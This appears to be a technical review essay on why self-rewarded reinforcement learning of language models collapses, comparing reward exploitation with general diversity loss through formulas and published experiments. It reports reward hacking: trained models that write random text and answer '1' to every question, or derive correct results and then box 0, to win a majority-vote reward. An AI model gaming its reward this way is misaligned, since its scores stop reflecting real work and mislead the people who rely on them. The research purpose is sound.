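# Reward exploitation and general diversity loss in the collapse of self-rewarded language models

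## How models are trained on their own rewards, and how the training collapses

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. After training a model to predict ordinary text, developers often add a stage of reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, science or programming. The model attempts each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

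Usually the score comes from an answer key or a set of tests (ground-truth training). Self-rewarded training does without both. Its score, an intrinsic reward, comes from the model's own outputs or probabilities: how often its attempts agree, say, or how peaked its token probabilities were. Models often improve under such training for a while and then get much worse, while the reward stays high or goes on rising. That later phase is the collapse. (The phrase "model collapse" also refers to a different phenomenon, the decay of models that developers pretrain repeatedly on text generated by earlier models.)

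There are two current explanations of the collapse, and a collapsed model should look different depending on which is correct. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the training works.

### The training loop

Each training step starts with a batch of questions. The current model writes several complete responses, called rollouts, to each question. The rollouts differ because token sampling is random. A typical rollout contains some reasoning, then a final answer in a marked place where a program can find it.

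Every rollout gets a reward, but the reward alone does not decide what happens to it. The algorithm compares it with the rewards of the other rollouts for the same question, and the result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage, $A_i$. The update then moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to response $y_i$ for question $x$. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative one less so.

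Two algorithms recur in this literature, and for present purposes they differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set it out, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation of the rewards of all $G$ rollouts for the question. GRPO also clips each update, which limits how far a single step can change the probability of a token. The other algorithm, RLOO (the letters stand for "REINFORCE leave-one-out"), compares each rollout with the average of the others:

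$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

If three of eight rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the other five earn 0, GRPO gives the three an advantage of about +1.29 and the five about −0.77. RLOO gives them about +0.71 and −0.43. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question at that step, whether the eight are all right or all wrong.

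Many set-ups add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two are identical. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. As He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, recall, this objective has a known optimum: the starting probability of each response, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the total is one. The formula gives some feeling for how weak the penalty usually is. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, set $\beta$ to 0.001. A response with reward 1 would then gain a factor of $e^{1000}$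 over a response with reward 0, so a run that reached its optimum would leave practically nothing on the unrewarded responses. A penalty of this size can slow the drift, but it hardly limits where the drift ends.

### Why train without reference answers

The main reason is the cost of producing answers and tests. Scoring can be automated, but somebody still has to supply an answer or a test for every new problem. Yang and colleagues point out that this is expensive in expert fields, and that open-ended tasks may have several acceptable answers. Shafayat and colleagues anticipate problems whose solutions no human knows.

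Another, more immediate use is *test-time* training, which adapts a deployed model to the questions it is being asked. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) motivates this approach by noting that new or specialised domains may have neither labelled data nor a reliable checker.

### Rewards from agreement

He and colleagues sort intrinsic rewards into two families, and the first looks at whether rollouts agree. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, and Shafayat and colleagues, whose method goes by the name SRT, arrived at the same majority-vote reward at about the same time. With $a_i$ for the final answer of rollout $i$,

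$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common answer among the rollouts for that question,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Majority voting rests on the intuition that an answer is more likely to be right when separate attempts agree on it. The term "majority" is loose, since the most common answer wins even with a small share of the votes. Zuo and colleagues draw 64 rollouts per question for the vote and train on 32 of them, while Shafayat and colleagues draw 32 and use them all for both voting and training.

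EMPO, from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, is a graded version. It sorts the rollouts into clusters with the same meaning and pays each rollout the share of the group that falls in its cluster:

$$r_i = \frac{|c(i)|}{G}.$$

The method clusters answers by meaning and rewards each answer by the share of rollouts in its cluster. An answer given by 10 of 16 rollouts receives 0.625, and one given by a single rollout receives about 0.06. Because the clusters depend on meaning, the method also works for free-form answers, where exact matching would fail. Zhang and colleagues drop the KL penalty. They expect the reward to permit trivial solutions, so they exclude questions on which the rollouts disagree very much or hardly at all.

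### Rewards from confidence

The second family needs no vote. It scores a rollout by the probabilities the model computed while writing it. Let $p_t$ be the next-token distribution at position $t$, $T$ the number of tokens in the response and $V$ the vocabulary. The entropy of $p_t$,

$$H(p_t) = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v) \log p_t(v),$$

is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. RENT, the method of Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, pays the negative of its average:

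$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t).$$

They compare the model to a student in an exam who has no outside help and can only rework an answer until it feels certain.

EM-RL, which Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, proposed, has a token-level form that is essentially the same reward, and a sequence-level form that pays the log-probability of the response actually written:

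$$r = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t(y_t).$$

Here the idea is that a response the model finds probable as a whole is more likely to be a good one. RLSC, the method of *Confidence Is All You Need* (2025), rests on the same idea without the logarithm. In the form He and colleagues give, its reward is the plain probability of the response:

$$r = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y_t).$$

Yang and colleagues write both EM-RL rewards as sums over the tokens, whereas He and colleagues divide by the length of the response. With a sum, each additional uncertain token lowers the reward, so the reward depends on the response's length.

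Intuitor, from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses self-certainty:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V|\, p_t(v)\big),$$

where $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems, so a response with high self-certainty should more often be correct. This sounds like entropy under another name, but the two can behave quite differently, because self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, including those the model would almost never choose. Take a vocabulary of four tokens. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17 and a self-certainty of 2.1. Change them to 0.97, 0.02, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and the entropy barely moves (0.15) while self-certainty jumps to 3.1.

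### Early gains, then a fall

Accuracy does improve early in training, sometimes by a lot. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on the questions of AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, without the answers. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model with self-certainty, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. The same model reached 63.6% with ground-truth training.

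Some of this improvement comes from better formatting. A model that does not put its answer in the expected place gets no credit, so almost any training that tidies its output will help. To measure this effect, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained models on a reward for correct formatting alone. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME, accuracy rose from 11.0% to 15.6% with the format reward and to 27.0% with the entropy reward. On the easy GSM8K problems, though, the format reward did as well as the entropy reward for that model.

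To explain how a model could learn from votes that are often wrong, Zuo and colleagues point to what they call lucky hits. When the winning answer is wrong, a rollout with a different wrong answer still correctly receives a reward of 0. At the start of their AIME run, the vote was right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Lucky hits cannot be the full explanation, because when the vote is wrong, every rollout that earns a reward of 1 is also wrong.

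I think *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) better explains the missing part.

Every question in a batch changes the same parameters, and at ordinary batch sizes a question's own rollouts account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore does harm only if it pushes in the same direction as the other wrong votes. In the five models Wilson and colleagues measured, the wrong votes pushed in unrelated directions and cancelled out, while the correct signals added up. In one batch the vote was wrong on 76 questions, and the update still raised the expected accuracy on 82% of them. Flipping up to 30% of the correct rewards at random preserved the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by a common rule destroyed it. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect self-rewarded training to fail where a model's errors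 are shared across questions.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with a majority-vote reward and once with ground-truth rewards. The two runs performed similarly at first. Later, in the majority-vote run, the reward kept rising while accuracy on three separate competitions fell, as did the share of rewards that agreed with the answer key. They repeated the experiment with five intrinsic rewards, varying the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. Training eventually degraded in nearly every setting, and the most stable combination they found lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The exception was training on very few problems.

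Other groups have seen the same pattern. Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy peak after 400 to 600 steps on the DAPO problems, while it kept rising under ground-truth training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a majority-vote run on science questions that ended with the model receiving full reward for wrong answers.

He and colleagues attribute both halves of the pattern to sharpening, the movement of probability towards what the model already favours. If 40% of a model's rollouts give the most common answer, the optimum formula above with $\beta = 1$ raises that share to 64%, and the next round starts from 64%. Whether this helps or hurts the model depends on whether the favoured answer is right. Sharpening can take many forms, and researchers disagree about which form causes the collapse.

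### Two explanations of the fall

One explanation for the collapse is reward exploitation. The reward is only a proxy for correctness, though at first the two are correlated. As training continues, the model learns to produce whatever feature the reward measures, at the expense of correctness, because that is easier than solving the problems. Shafayat and colleagues explain their own runs this way, since the majority-vote reward favors consistent answers whether or not they are right. If so, a different reward should lead to a different kind of bad output.

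The other view is that the model loses diversity in general. Repeated training on its own preferred outputs narrows its wording, lines of reasoning and answers together. The model gets worse because it stops trying the alternatives that hard problems require, and the particular reward matters little. He et al. summarise one version of this idea, in which the early gains come from learning the output format and the later damage comes from suppressing the uncertain, transitional words that reasoning depends on.

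*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) lists reward hacking and reduced exploration among the known failures. Both can happen in the same run.

### What researchers measure

Since the explanations differ over what narrows, it matters at which level one looks for the narrowing.

Token entropy, the lowest level, is $H(p_t)$ from above, averaged over a response. If the model splits its probability equally between two tokens, the entropy at that position is 0.69. Yang and colleagues warn against confusing token entropy with the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, and against reading either as a probability of being correct.

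Per-question answer entropy ignores the wording and looks only at the final answers. If a share $q_a$ of the rollouts for one question gives answer $a$, it is

$$-\sum_a q_a \log q_a,$$

which is the quantity Zhang and colleagues call semantic entropy, with clusters of meaning in place of exact answers. It is zero when all rollouts agree. A low value is not a bad sign in itself, because a model that always found the right answer would also score zero.

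Pooled answer entropy is the same formula applied to the answers to all questions together. If 1,000 questions have 1,000 different correct answers, a perfect model has a per-question entropy of zero and a pooled entropy of 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. A model that answers "0" to everything scores zero on both.

The KL divergence from the starting model measures how far training has moved the model. Researchers estimate it by averaging $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over rollouts of the current model. It doesn't show how the model's outputs have changed, so a large value is consistent with either reward exploitation or general diversity loss.

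Two cruder measurements detect changes in the text. Response length is the average number of tokens in a rollout. Repetition rate is the share of short word sequences in a response that repeat earlier ones.

Held-out accuracy is the share of correct responses on questions outside the training set. He and colleagues average it over 32 responses per question, because accuracy from a single response per question is noisy on competitions with only a few dozen problems. This is the only measurement here that needs an answer key, so the collapse is hard to detect when no answer key exists, which is the situation people designed self-rewarded training for. Shafayat and colleagues suggest setting aside a small labelled set and stopping training when accuracy on it peaks.

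## What each explanation predicts

Reward exploitation is a special case of reward hacking, which has a formal definition. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions: the true one, which the designer cares about, and a proxy, which training uses. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a model $\pi$ and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two models $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

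$$\tilde J(\pi) < \tilde J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) > J(\pi'),$$

so that a move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. In their example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms but gets a reward only for the attic. It then scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms.

The problem with this definition is that it makes nearly every proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all possible policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more demanding definition. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and a policy optimised for the proxy must end up with a lower true reward than that base policy. For example, average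 speed is a sensible proxy for traffic flow as long as people drive normally, but self-driving cars optimised for it blocked the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move fast. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition and describes it as less strict than the earlier one.

For self-rewarded training, the base policy is the starting model, the proxy is the intrinsic reward and the true reward is correctness. Anyone with an answer key can check both conditions. If 50 of 100 rollouts are correct and 50 earn the reward, with 40 in both groups, the correlation is 0.6 and the first condition holds. The second condition excludes some collapses. If accuracy climbs from 30% to 45% and then falls to 35% while the reward keeps rising, the run has collapsed, but it isn't reward hacking by this definition because the model is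 still more accurate than it was at the start.

Both definitions assume a reward function fixed in advance, but an intrinsic reward changes with the model, so the same response can earn a vote reward of 1 at one step and 0 at the next. Researchers can still compare the starting model's average reward and accuracy with the collapsed model's.

A bigger limitation is that meeting the definition doesn't show what caused the collapse. A model that had lost diversity of every kind would also meet it, because its answers would agree with each other almost perfectly but have low accuracy. An experiment can directly measure the initial correlation and the final accuracy, but finding out whether the particular reward was responsible requires changing the reward and checking whether the collapsed outputs change with it.

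### Answers that depend on the question

Agreement among the rollouts for one question is different from sameness across questions, and a standard identity separates the two. Let $X$ be a question drawn at random from the training set and $A$ the model's final answer to it. Then

$$H(A) = H(A \mid X) + I(X;A).$$

The left side is the pooled answer entropy. The first term on the right is the per-question answer entropy, averaged over questions. The second is the mutual information between question and answer, which measures how much knowing an answer reduces uncertainty about which question it belongs to. With base-2 logarithms, all three are in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats, the unit used so far).

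Take four questions whose correct answers are 3, 7, 12 and 20, and four models. The last column assumes a large number of rollouts.

| Model | Per-question entropy | Mutual information | Pooled entropy | Vote reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right half the time, otherwise one of the other three answers at random | 1.79 | 0.21 | 2 | about 0.5 |
| Its own fixed answer to each question | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
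| Always "1" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One of the four answers at random, whatever the question | 2 | 0 | 2 | about 0.25 |

The first row could be a model before training. The models in the second and third rows both earn the full vote reward, but their pooled entropies are 2 bits and 0 bits respectively. The second model's answers could all be wrong, such as 7 for the first question and 3 for the second, and its entropies would be the same.

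Shafayat and colleagues argue that giving the same response to every input is an optimal policy under their majority-vote reward. This is true, but answering every question correctly is also optimal, so the argument shows only that the reward permits a constant answer. For training to end there, the constant answer must also be easier to reach than the correct ones, as they go on to argue.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, apply the same identity to a model's reasoning text instead of its answers. They train agents that act over several turns, and they describe a failure called *template collapse*, in which the reasoning varies from rollout to rollout but hardly depends on the input. Ordinary entropy stays high throughout. To detect the failure, they compute how probable a piece of reasoning is under each input in the batch. If the reasoning no longer depends on the input, choosing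 the input that makes it most probable identifies the true source only at the rate of chance, which is 1.6% with 64 inputs. One of their mutual-information measures correlated at +0.39 with final performance, while entropy measures correlated slightly negatively.

Their explanation of template collapse doesn't involve the content of the reward. When all rollouts for an input earn nearly the same reward, the task contributes little to the update. The update then comes mostly from the KL penalty and any entropy bonus, which act on all inputs alike and reduce the differences between responses to different inputs. Low mutual information alone is therefore not evidence of reward exploitation. The default set-up of He and colleagues has neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, so this cause doesn't apply there.

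### What a majority vote should do to one question

He and colleagues prove a theorem about majority-vote training. Let $p$ be the total probability of the responses that end in the majority answer. If training kept the current reward fixed and ran all the way to the optimum given earlier, their share would become

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}.$$

For $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 1$, this is 1.63 divided by 2.03, or about 0.80. Repeating the calculation from each new value gives 0.92, 0.97 and 0.99. The distance from 1 shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01. The ratio of each distance to the previous one approaches $e^{-1/\beta}$, here 0.37, which is the geometric convergence in the theorem.

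Actual training is slower because it takes one gradient step per round instead of running to the optimum. In the proof, each step therefore covers only a fraction of the distance to the optimum. If the fraction is a tenth, the first step goes from 0.60 to 0.62, and near the end the distance from 1 shrinks by about 6% per step instead of 63%.

In the theorem, the KL penalty is also measured from the current model, which changes every round. A penalty measured from the original model would keep the share at 0.80 permanently. The penalties in use are too weak for this difference to matter much.

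The more interesting part is what the model looks like at the end. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model, the limit policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \text{ with majority answer}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}$$

for responses that reach the majority answer, and zero for all others. Say that three lines of reasoning lead to the majority answer, with starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They end at 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, still in the ratio 3:2:1. The entropy among them is 1.46 bits before training and 1.46 bits after it. The model has lost every other answer, but none of its variety in reaching this one. If training followed the theorem, then, a model that had collapsed under a vote reward would agree on its answers and still reason in many ways. General diversity loss predicts that one line of reasoning crowds out the others as well.

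Real training probably narrows the reasoning somewhat, even under a vote. In the theorem, the update multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by the same factor, but an ordinary policy-gradient step does not. In a model with a separate adjustable score for each response, the step raises a rewarded response's score in proportion to its current probability, so the score of the response at 0.3 rises three times as much as the score of the one at 0.1.

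GRPO may add to this because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When seven of eight rollouts agree, the seven get an advantage of +0.38 each and the dissenter gets −2.65. When 31 of 32 agree, the values are +0.18 and −5.57. *JURY-RL* (2026) argues that these growing penalties suppress exploration and reduce token entropy, pushing the model towards a single mode. But dissenters also become rarer, and the penalty multiplied by their share of the group falls from 0.33 to 0.17 between these two cases. The same arithmetic applies to any reward of 0 or 1, including a ground-truth reward, so if the effect is real, ground-truth training with GRPO should show it too. The fair comparison for a majority-vote run is therefore a ground-truth run with the same algorithm.

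### When the majority changes

The theorem assumes that every update makes some progress and that the majority answer never changes. He et al. tested both assumptions on four problems from MATH500, training on each one separately with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer stayed the same throughout training on all four problems, and its share of the rollouts rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to more than 98% after 50 steps.

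These conditions are much more favorable than those of a normal run, which by default has eight rollouts per question and thousands of questions. One of the four majority answers started with a probability of 12.7%. An answer with that probability is missing from about a third of groups of eight rollouts, and in those groups another answer wins the vote.

In *PowerFlow*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive a stable majority instead of assuming it. For any group of rollouts in which a rival wins the vote, swapping its count with that of the most probable answer gives a more probable group in which the most probable answer wins. On average, then, the most probable answer receives more reward than any rival, and its lead grows. The proof requires a single most probable answer at the start and covers only the average update, not the votes a model actually samples.

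*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies those sampled votes for multiple-choice questions with one-token answers. When two answers start close together, a few groups that happen to vote for the runner-up can put it ahead, and the reward then favours it. In an illustrative simulation with groups of eight, this happened in 30% of runs. The chance of such a reversal falls as the initial gap widens, following the tail of a normal distribution. Reversals also happen early. For the 1,792 questions that reached a settled answer and then stayed in training up to step 300, that answer never changed. So the assumption seems weakest at the start of training and quite safe later.

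Training on many questions at once creates another problem, because updates for one question change the answers to others. Ding (2026) points out in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that a theory of single questions does not explain why all questions would move to the same answer. In Ding's model, questions share parameters, so updates for other questions can overturn a question's majority answer.

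For the four questions above, the theorem predicts that the model moves from the first row of the table to the second, raising mutual information from 0.21 to 2 bits. Under the theorem, the model can end up always answering "1" only if "1" was the majority answer to every question from the start. If a run ends with one answer to everything, the stable-majority assumption has most likely failed. That outcome is still consistent with reward exploitation, because the constant answer earns the full reward.

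One of He and colleagues' own checks also produced a drop in accuracy that their theorem does not explain. They sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 questions, fixed the rewards by majority vote and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The vote reward reached 1.0, which they take as confirmation that training can reach the predicted optimum, but accuracy on three held-out competitions fell to zero. The theorem's limit policy describes only the training questions.

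### One formula for the other rewards

To extend the analysis, He and colleagues write most intrinsic rewards in a common form:

$$r = \psi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} H(q_i, \pi_i)\right), \qquad H(q,\pi) = -\sum_v q(v)\log \pi(v).$$

The cross-entropy $H(q,\pi)$ is large when $\pi$ assigns low probability to outcomes that are likely under $q$. The model's distribution is $\pi_i$, $q_i$ is a reference distribution called the anchor, and $\psi$ is an increasing function. The set $I$ contains either all token positions or a single element for the final answer. The sign $\sigma$ is −1 if the reward increases with closeness to the anchor and +1 if it increases with distance from it.

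The rewards differ in their choice of anchor. An anchor that puts all its probability on the token the model wrote, with $\sigma = -1$, gives the average log-probability of the response. An anchor equal to the model's own distribution gives negative token entropy. A uniform anchor with $\sigma = +1$ gives self-certainty, up to a constant. EMPO and the majority vote use distributions over answers, and the vote is included only in the limit of infinitely many rollouts.

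He et al. then argue that under all rewards with $\sigma = -1$, a more probable response earns a higher reward. Training makes that response more probable still, which raises its reward again. They present this as a proof sketch and exclude self-certainty, under which a very improbable response can also score well.

The argument holds for the plain probability of a response, and for a vote when the responses being compared have different answers. It fails for rewards averaged over tokens if the responses differ in length. A response of ten tokens with probability 0.9 each has a total probability of 0.35 and an average log-probability of −0.105. A response of a hundred tokens with probability 0.98 each has a total probability of 0.13 and an average log-probability of −0.020, so it gets a higher reward despite being less probable. The common formula therefore explains why all these rewards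 push towards certainty, but it leaves out the differences between them that are needed for an experiment.

The table lists those differences. Its last column covers the strict form of general diversity loss, in which the narrowing doesn't depend on the reward.

| Reward | What scores highest | Reward exploitation predicts | General diversity loss predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The same final answer in every rollout for a question | Fixed answers, possibly one for all questions, after varied reasoning | Reasoning and wording narrow along with the answers |
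| Share of the group with the same meaning (EMPO) | One meaning in every rollout | One meaning in varied words | One meaning in one wording |
| Probability of the response (RLSC) | A few nearly certain tokens | Very short responses | Responses no shorter than under other rewards |
| Average log-probability (EM-RL, divided by length) or average negative token entropy (RENT, EM-RL) | Nearly certain tokens throughout | Padding with repeated, predictable text | No more repetition than under other rewards |
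| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | All unlikely tokens pushed close to zero probability | Self-certainty keeps climbing after token entropy has levelled off, helped by any added text that scores well | The two level off together |
| Ground truth | Correct answers | No collapse | The same narrowing and, in time, the same fall in accuracy |

A single run can partly match both columns. For example, a model might converge on one answer to every question while losing half the variety in its reasoning.

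### The hard case of confidence rewards

Token entropy is a useful test when the reward is a majority vote, because the vote does not depend on it. If token entropy stays high while accuracy collapses, that is evidence against general diversity loss. The test cannot separate the two explanations for confidence rewards, because these rewards come close to measuring low token entropy directly, so both explanations predict a model with very low entropy. *PRISM* (2026) states that all these methods essentially minimise entropy, however differently their inventors interpret them.

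Variety of reasoning does not help distinguish the two explanations either. Chen and colleagues consider a reward equal to the log-probability of a response under the starting model. The optimum then raises each starting probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales. With $\beta = 1$, this squares the probabilities, so the ratio among the three lines of reasoning from before changes from 3:2:1 to 9:4:1, and their entropy drops from 1.46 to 1.20 bits. Such narrowing would count against pure reward exploitation if the reward were a vote, but optimizing the log-probability reward produces it directly.

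Side effects on response length can still separate the explanations, because a reward for confidence can favour shorter or longer responses depending on whether its formula divides by length. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a response of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.36 and one of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.00004, so a reward for plain probability favours short responses. A reward for average log-probability can favour padding instead: if a response of 100 tokens has an average of −0.30, appending 300 easily predicted tokens at −0.01 each improves the average to about −0.08, although the model has solved nothing. If the reward sums the log-probabilities without dividing by length, the same padding lowers it from −30 to −33.

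Chen and colleagues ran a version of this comparison. When they rewarded high probability for the whole response, responses became very short almost immediately. When they divided the reward by length, accuracy improved for a while and then declined as the model exploited the reward by repeating tokens. Both rewards favour confident text, so a loss of diversity that did not depend on the reward formula would not explain why responses became short in one run and repetitive in the other. This evidence applies only partly to self-rewarded training as defined here, because the probabilities came from the fixed starting model rather than the model being trained. The five rewards that He and colleagues compared did come from the model being trained, and they also failed in different ways.

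Besides length and repetition, where a model loses diversity can also help distinguish the two explanations. RLSF, another reward in He and colleagues' survey, measures the gap between the two most probable tokens, but only in the final answer, so the reasoning before it does not directly affect the score. A collapsed model that gives confident answers after varied reasoning would therefore fit reward exploitation, while one with low entropy from the first token on would fit general diversity loss.

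## Majority voting: the same answer to every question

Shafayat and colleagues give the most detailed record of a collapse under a majority-vote reward. They used RLOO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 problems from the DAPO set, most of which come from a website where students practise for mathematics competitions. Each step used 16 questions, with 32 rollouts per question. They excluded rollouts without a readable answer from the vote, and dropped a question from the step if none of its rollouts had one.

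Average accuracy on three competitions outside the training set (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC) roughly doubled early in the run. It peaked at 400 to 600 steps, reaching about 75% of what ground-truth training eventually achieved, then fell on all three competitions. As accuracy began to fall, the vote reward suddenly jumped and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

At 16 questions per step, one pass through the problems takes about 1,090 steps, so at the peak the model had trained on between 6,400 and 9,600 questions, roughly half the set. If each pass shows every question once, the model had not seen any question twice, so learning a fixed answer to a particular question would not have helped. The reward jump must then have come from something that worked on questions new to the model.

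Shafayat and colleagues then looked at what the model was writing. After 1,200 steps it gave the answer `\boxed{1}` to every question (`\boxed` is the formatting command that marks a final answer). They print three examples, next to what the same model wrote before training:

| Question | Correct answer | Before training | After 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5? | 8 | Sets up the right conditions | `espionage— \boxed{1}` |
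| What is $2^3-1^3+4^3-3^3+\dots+18^3-17^3$? | 3159 | Writes a program, answers 4046 | `drained, \boxed{1} Zac MemoryStream` |
| For which bases $b>9$ does $17_b$ divide $97_b$? | 21 and 49 | Converts to base 10, starts a program | `-/////\boxed{1}` |

This is the third row of the earlier table of four models, the one that always answers "1".

They repeated the experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a model twice the size with different pretraining and no later training on reasoning. Accuracy collapsed on DAPO again, this time across four test sets. All the printed samples come from the smaller model, so the repeat confirms the fall in accuracy but doesn't show what the larger model was writing.

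### The text before the answer

The text before the answer is the part of these outputs that best distinguishes reward exploitation from general diversity loss. Shafayat and colleagues describe it as having "very high entropy" and as essentially random. So the model's wording had become more varied than before, even though its answers had lost all their variety, both within a question and across questions. General diversity loss should have produced a stock phrase before every answer, rather than unrelated words such as "espionage" in a response to a problem about perfect squares.

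Reward exploitation explains this much better. The vote depends only on the final answer, so a rollout of random words gets the same reward as a careful derivation if both end with the answer 1. Once all 32 rollouts agree, the vote gives no rollout an advantage over another, and only the very weak KL penalty still affects the wording.

Reasoning through the question may even have lowered a rollout's chance of reward. A rollout that works through the first problem in the table might reach 8, or slip and reach 9, and neither answer is rewarded if most of the others say 1. Training would then reduce the probability of text that carries information from the question into the answer. This is an inference that nobody tested on these runs, and it would explain only why the reasoning disappeared, not why the text became more random. Under the sharpening theorem, the model keeps its original mix of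 routes to the majority answer, and the original model did not write "drained" before its answers. The growing randomness is compatible with reward exploitation, but the theory of the vote doesn't predict it.

The description of high entropy comes from reading outputs by hand. A run on the easiest third of the problems, which did not collapse, offers some indirect support. Shafayat and colleagues tracked entropy in that run and report that it "does not explode", in contrast to the full run.

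Someone who attributes the collapse to general diversity loss could reasonably reply that the diversity that matters is in lines of reasoning, and that the collapsed model has none left because noise varies only the tokens. The DAPO samples rule out a narrowing of the wording, but they don't refute this reply, since a model that writes gibberish has clearly also lost its approaches to the problem.

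### Correct reasoning, then zero

The reasoning survived in another collapsed model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports on Qwen2.5-3B, a general three-billion-parameter model, after majority-vote training on science questions. The study's majority-vote runs used 1,024 problems, 64 per step. The starting model had solved each problem in at least one but not all of 16 attempts. For each problem, the model wrote 16 responses for the vote, and GRPO trained on the first eight. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

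The study prints two rollouts from step 846. The first problem is to make a sucrose solution with a mole fraction of 0.0348, using 100 g of water. The model correctly calculates that this takes 0.2 moles of sucrose at 342 g per mole, or 68.4 g. The second is to find the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque $\tau_0$ and a friction torque $-k\omega$, and the model correctly derives $\tau_0/k$. It then gives 0 as its final answer to both. All the rollouts agreed on 0, so both earned the full reward.

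In both rollouts, the model found the right answer and wrote it down, but put a different one in the box. These errors therefore can't come from a failure to try alternatives, which is how general diversity loss is supposed to lower accuracy. The failure is almost the opposite of template collapse, because the reasoning still depends on the question even though the final answer doesn't.

However, two rollouts from two different problems show only that useful reasoning survived, not how many different ways the model would have reached 68.4 g over a few dozen attempts. The variety of reasoning within a question may well have shrunk.

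It is also unclear how common such rollouts were. The study uses a language model to judge whether a response's reasoning supports its final answer, with a score of 0, ½ or 1. This judge could have been used to count them, since both of these rollouts should score 0, but the study reports scores only from runs with ground-truth rewards. In ground-truth runs on eight mathematics problems, a Llama model produced more varied reasoning than the Qwen models but generalised worse, so the study concludes that diversity on its own is a poor guide to whether training will work.

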